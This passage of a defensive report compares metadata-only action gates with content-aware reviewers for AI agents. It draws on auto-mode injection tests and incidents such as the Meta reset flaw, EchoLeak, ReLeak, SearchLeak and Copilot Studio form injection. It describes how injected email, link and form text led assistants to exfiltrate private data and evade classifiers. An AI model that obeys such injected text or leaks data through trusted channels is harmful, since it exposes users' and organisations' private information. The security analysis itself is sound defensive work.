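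Auto mode can account for little of this result, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with its checks switched off. The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex is more informative about gates. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic reviewer, so the reviewer probably prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI released a new version of this reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results, and it might do better.

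The ten runs of each scenario are likely to succeed or fail together, so the test is closer to 72 separate trials than to 720. No successes in 72 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4% on similar attacks. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to the newer models or to auto mode.

Simon Willison, the programmer who named the lethal trifecta, accepted in a blog post that auto mode is a better solution than constant prompts. But he noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and he asked for more independent confirmation of the injection results. He preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Constantin (2026) later reported in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that an outside researcher's attacks on Claude Code in auto mode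 had succeeded in up to 80% of attempts in a small targeted test. This result can't be averaged with the zero in 720, because it measures how well auto mode resists someone who has studied it.

### Adding metadata to a content-aware reviewer

Anthropic's most recent improvements to the classifier came largely from giving it more context about a request. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real programming sessions. It gave Anthropic one set of the successful attacks and held back another.

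Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier two more kinds of information. Auto mode now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the agent sends code to a repository, where a project's code and history are stored. The classifier also receives the repository's current status before a command that could discard unsaved work, which shows what the command would delete. Anthropic also gave the classifier clearer rules about where secrets and confidential data may go.

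On the attacks that Apollo had kept back, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This is fairly good evidence of a real improvement, because Anthropic never saw the attacks Apollo kept back and so couldn't have tuned the classifier to them.

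It is less certain how much of the improvement came from the metadata, because Anthropic changed the rules at the same time. Anthropic also published no false-positive rate for the new version, so the classifier may have caught more attacks partly by blocking more requests overall. Knowing the destination would still help, because the classifier cannot tell from a company's code alone whether an agent is sending it to the company's own private repository, which is routine, or to a public one, which is a leak.

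The repository's status could similarly help with commands that look identical but have different effects. A command that resets a project is harmless if the user has saved everything, but could destroy a day's work if not. Checking the status shows which is the case without a trial run. This works because the reset command has a known effect on a known set of files. The status would be much less useful for judging a script that could do anything.

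Anthropic lets organisations supply some of this information by listing the repositories, storage and websites they trust. The classifier treats any other destination as a possible leak. The list is system-set, but someone has to keep it up to date, because a repository that was private when the company listed it may since have become public.

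## Incidents in which the request looked permitted

Five cases made public in 2025 and 2026 show how harmful requests get through in widely used products. In one, attackers widely exploited a flaw in Meta's support assistant for Instagram. Security researchers found three other flaws in Microsoft's Copilot assistants, and the fifth case was a Copilot fault that involved no attacker. Meta and Microsoft have described the flaws but not every check inside their products, so we have partly inferred what information an action gate would have had in each case.

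### Password resets sent to strangers

Meta's AI support tool helps people who are locked out of their Instagram accounts. A user can ask it to send a password reset link to their email address. In the spring of 2026, attackers named other people's accounts, gave email addresses of their own, and received the links.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says the system did not properly verify that the email address provided matched the one on the account. Meta maintains that the AI tool "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in a separate part of the code. News outlets put more of the blame on the chatbot. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, the chatbot changed an account's email address without verifying who was asking. The two versions differ on which component failed, but in both, no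 working check connected the requester to the account.

A gate in front of the reset tool would have seen a real account, a valid email address and a support assistant that was allowed to send reset links. The requester's location may have looked right too. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* describes videos in which attackers said they had used VPNs to make their connections appear to come from near the account's owner. Meta's letter doesn't mention location, so it is unclear whether the system used it. If it did, it relied on a field that the attacker could falsify, even though the assistant could not.

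The system did not check whether the email address belonged to the account. Meta already had the registered address, so a gate could have compared the two addresses without reading the conversation. Reading it would not have replaced this check, because a real owner and an attacker can both write that they are locked out and need a link. The assistant was a confused deputy, using Meta's authority over accounts for people who had no right to them.

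The comparison would also block some real owners. Someone who has lost access to an old email account may need a link sent to a new one, and would then have to prove their identity in another way.

The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) records that a breach affecting 20,225 people began on 17 April and was discovered 44 days later, on 31 May. That is an average of about 460 people a day. The true number may be lower, since Meta told Nebraska that its count of 37 users there was an upper bound because some of them may have been owners recovering their own accounts. The system was supposed to reject every unregistered address, so a daily count of links sent to such addresses should have been zero. That count uses only metadata and could have exposed the bug within days.

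An attacker could reset the password of an account with two-factor authentication but still couldn't log in, because login also required a second proof of identity. This second check did not depend on the support tool, so the bug did not disable it.

Meta wrote that it disabled the tool and cancelled the outstanding links on the day it identified the attacks. The Next Web reported that hijackings continued for a day after Meta had declared the problem fixed. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reported that Meta also removed the faulty code path. Meta promised to check email addresses against account records before any reset once the tool returns, and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms. These changes add a metadata check and don't require the chatbot to get better at detecting lies.

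### Confidential emails in two folders

In the second case, the metadata was correct and complete, but the software did not act on it. Organisations that use Microsoft 365 can label emails and documents as confidential and set a data loss prevention rule that keeps Copilot from processing them. In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised some labelled emails anyway. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes a Microsoft advisory that attributes this to a "code issue" in the handling of the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Emails in other folders seemed unaffected.

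A gate would have had access to the signed-in user, the folder and the label, which was enough information to refuse the request. Those fields were all accurate, and nobody had passed the request through a trusted tool to make it look legitimate. But the rule did not take effect in two of the places where labelled emails were stored.

The rule worked after Microsoft fixed the fault. Office 365 IT Pros sent an email labelled confidential about an invented project, then asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. The refusal still revealed that a matching email existed. That was harmless because the person asking had written the email, but it could matter if a similar rule protected other people's files.

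The fault did limited harm. Microsoft said that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see (McMahon, *Microsoft error sees confidential emails exposed to AI tool Copilot*, BBC News). The users had written the affected emails themselves. A notice about the fault appeared on a support site for National Health Service staff in England, but the service told the BBC that no patient information had been exposed. Even so, Copilot processed emails that the organisations had decided it should not process.

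A reviewer that read the content would have been a poor substitute for the label rule. It would have seen a user asking for a summary of her own email and probably found nothing wrong. A language model reviewer would also have had to process the confidential text to reach a decision, which could break the policy it was meant to enforce.

Customers first reported the fault on 21 January, and Microsoft's advisory is dated 3 February. By 10 February, Microsoft was distributing a fix, which it described to the BBC as a worldwide configuration update. Office 365 IT Pros pointed out that Microsoft could easily have tested the Sent Items folder before release. An organisation could run a similar test by putting a harmless labelled message in every folder Copilot can search and asking Copilot about it after each update.

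A label may also protect less than its name suggests. According to Microsoft documentation quoted in Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email*, labelled content that is excluded from Copilot in certain Office programs remains available to it elsewhere, such as in Teams. Someone who sees "confidential" on a file therefore can't tell from the label alone which assistants are blocked from reading it.

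### EchoLeak and a trusted Microsoft address

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider obtain an organisation's private data by sending one email, without the recipient clicking on anything. When Copilot later used the email while answering a request, text in the email could lead it to collect private data and put it into a web address, which the application loaded automatically.

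Each step looked permitted. The user had signed in, Copilot was allowed to read that user's files, and the data left through a Microsoft domain that the application allowed. A gate that checked only the caller, the tool and the destination would have let every step through. Detecting the problem would have required evidence that the instruction came from an outsider's email and that the web address contained private data.

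Content checks were in place, but they failed. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, reports that the attack evaded a Microsoft classifier designed to detect injected instructions and got around a measure that removed links. The classifier judged incoming text, whereas a reviewer of the outgoing request could have compared the data in the web address with what the user had asked for.

An origin rule could have stopped the leak without judging whether the email looked malicious. Once an outsider's text had entered Copilot's context, the rule would have kept the application from automatically loading any address Copilot wrote. Copilot could still have answered the user, though perhaps without images. OpenAI's crawler check on web addresses would probably have worked too, since an address containing a company's private data is unlikely to be on the public web.

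The security company Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, according to Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, according to the security company Field Effect, so customers did not have to act. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously. Microsoft's advisory calls the problem "AI command injection", which identifies the type of flaw but not which check the fix changed.

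The repair did not end leaks of this kind. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes three more ways to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by email without a click. Simonovich works for Cato Networks, which sells protection against such attacks. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the data could leave through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran. The code ran in a sandbox that was supposed to block outgoing traffic but failed to.

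Microsoft patched the three flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026, and the researchers knew of no real attacks. The separate dates suggest that Microsoft fixed each flaw individually. That protects users against the reported attacks, but an email can still reach the model as text that it might treat as an instruction. A gate has to cover every route by which data can leave, including images and code, which users may not think of as ways to send data.

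### SearchLeak and an approved search engine

SearchLeak, which became public in June 2026, also sent data through a service that Copilot trusted, in this case Bing, Microsoft's public search engine.

According to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*, researchers at the security company Varonis combined three flaws. When the victim clicked a link, Copilot searched the victim's mail or files for particular information. An attacker could then send the results out through Bing, because the page's security policy allowed contact with Bing, and Bing's servers could be made to contact other sites. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that emails, security codes and confidential files were at risk.

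The destination field accurately named Bing as the recipient of the data. But Bing then passed the data on from Microsoft's servers, and a gate beside Copilot would not have seen that second transfer. Removing Bing from the list of approved sites would have stopped this leak, but it would also have broken any legitimate feature that relied on Bing.

The caller field was also accurate. eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the attack used trusted Microsoft domains and the permissions the user already had. The user had clicked the link, but the attacker had written the search in it. An origin label would have helped only if it distinguished text the user typed from text that arrived in a link. If the system had labeled everything in the search box "user", a gate would have mistaken the attacker's search for the user's.

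A content-aware reviewer could have found private emails in the outgoing request if it read the request before it was sent to Bing. The search itself would have been harder to judge, because people often search their own mailboxes for a security code and the wording would not prove that anything was wrong.

Varonis called the flaw critical, while Microsoft rated it 6.5 out of 10, partly because the victim had to click. The need for a click makes an attack harder, but a click is weak evidence that the user wanted Copilot to run the search.

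Microsoft has patched the flaw. The attack needed all three weaknesses, so Microsoft could have stopped it by fixing any one of them. The patch therefore may not have changed how Copilot treats approved destinations.

### Strangers' text in a company form

Organisations use Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build their own agents, some of which respond to forms that customers or other outsiders fill in. The security company Capsule Security found that text in such a form could override an agent's instructions and lead it to send data to a server the attacker controlled, as reported in CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026).

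A gate would have received a request from an approved agent to read data it was allowed to read, after a form it was supposed to process had started it. The form's existence showed only that somebody had submitted it. The gate lacked an origin label showing which words in the form came from the company and which came from a stranger. With that label, a rule could have allowed the agent to record a customer's comment but not to choose a recipient or retrieve other customers' data because of the comment.

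A destination rule could also have blocked the request in this case. If the agent only needed to contact the company's own systems, the rule could have allowed those and excluded the attacker's server. It would have failed if the data could also leave through an approved service, as in SearchLeak.

The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520*, classifies the flaw as command injection, in which a program fails to separate the data it receives from the commands it runs. According to the record, the flaw exposes sensitive information to an attacker who does not need to log in. For older kinds of command injection, programmers can often mark input so that the software never treats it as a command, but language models have no equally firm boundary between data and commands.

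Capsule reported the flaw on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026. Microsoft applied the patch within its cloud service, according to SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-21520*. The public record indicates that the patch closed the reported route to sensitive data, but not that it made Copilot Studio agents immune to instructions in forms. Claw Times reports that the patch did not fully prevent data from leaving, but this is unconfirmed and may refer to a leak that Capsule produced in its own tests of the flaw.

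SentinelOne advises organisations to watch for bulk reads of agents' settings and connection details, and to replace any passwords that may have leaked. An alert for bulk reads can work without seeing the requests' content, but it would probably miss an agent that sent out a single customer's record.

Capsule found a similar flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product. Salesforce said it had fixed the specific case, and according to Claw Times it now requires human confirmation by default when an agent acts by email. The person confirming may know that no one at the company asked for the email, but if they see only the recipient and the subject line, they have little more information than a metadata-only gate. Showing the full text helps only if the person reads it, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

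### What would have stopped each case

The judgements in this table are the author's inferences from the published accounts, not test results. "True fields" includes facts that the real systems lacked or ignored, such as who wrote an instruction.

| Case | Metadata-only rule with true fields | Content-aware reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Meta support assistant | Yes, by comparing the email address with the account's records | No, if it had only the conversation |
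| Confidential emails in Copilot | Yes, by applying the existing label rule in every folder | Probably not, because users were asking about their own emails |
| EchoLeak | Yes with an origin rule, no with a list of trusted destinations | Possibly, by reading the outgoing request; a check on incoming text failed |
| SearchLeak | Yes with an origin rule that separates typed text from text in links, no with a list that includes Bing | Possibly, by reading the request before it reached Bing |
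| Copilot Studio | Yes, with an origin rule or a strict list of destinations | Possibly, by comparing the agent's action with the purpose of the form |

"Neither" does not appear in the table, but this is weak evidence that true metadata is usually enough, because the field that would have made the difference is easy to identify after an incident. The designers would have had to choose that field in advance, collect it reliably and apply the rule to every route.

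The rules also differ in how much legitimate work they would block. Checking the label in two more folders would block only what the organisation had already decided to exclude. A broad origin rule would be far more disruptive, because Copilot's ordinary work includes reading emails from outsiders. Using one label per session was also disruptive in the tests by Palumbo and colleagues. A rule that only stopped Copilot from automatically loading web addresses would disrupt much less work, but it would not cover the other ways ReLeak got data out.

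The "possibly" entries assume a reviewer that reads outgoing requests. Private data in a web address would be concrete evidence, but the reviewer might miss data in a form it did not recognise.

### What case reports cannot show

These reports describe failures and leave out the requests that gates handled correctly. The EchoLeak report would look the same whether Microsoft's classifier had stopped half of all malicious emails or 99,999 of every 100,000, because one email that gets through is enough to produce a report. The Meta case gives a count of accounts but not the number of reset requests that the system handled or correctly refused, so it can't be used to calculate a false-negative rate either.

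The reports cannot establish how common these failures are, because security researchers look for attacks that work and seldom publish the ones that don't. Willison described EchoLeak as a variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, so the problem was not confined to Copilot, but his description doesn't show what share of products had it.

Four of the five cases involve Microsoft, but this does not show that its assistants are less safe than others. Many organisations use them, which makes them attractive to researchers, and Microsoft assigns public identifiers to flaws in its cloud services. Salesforce had not assigned one to the similar flaw in Agentforce when Capsule published its findings. Flaws that companies repair without an announcement are missing from this count.

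A lack of known attacks is also weaker evidence than it seems. If data leaves through an approved service under a valid account, the logs may show nothing unusual. The takeovers at Meta continued for six weeks before the company discovered them, even though many victims lost access to their accounts and had reason to complain. But someone whose emails an attacker has copied may never notice.

To estimate how often a gate fails, researchers would need a random sample of the requests it allowed and reviewers who knew what each user had wanted. For an assistant like Copilot, the reviewers would have to open private emails and files, which is the exposure a metadata-only gate is supposed to avoid.
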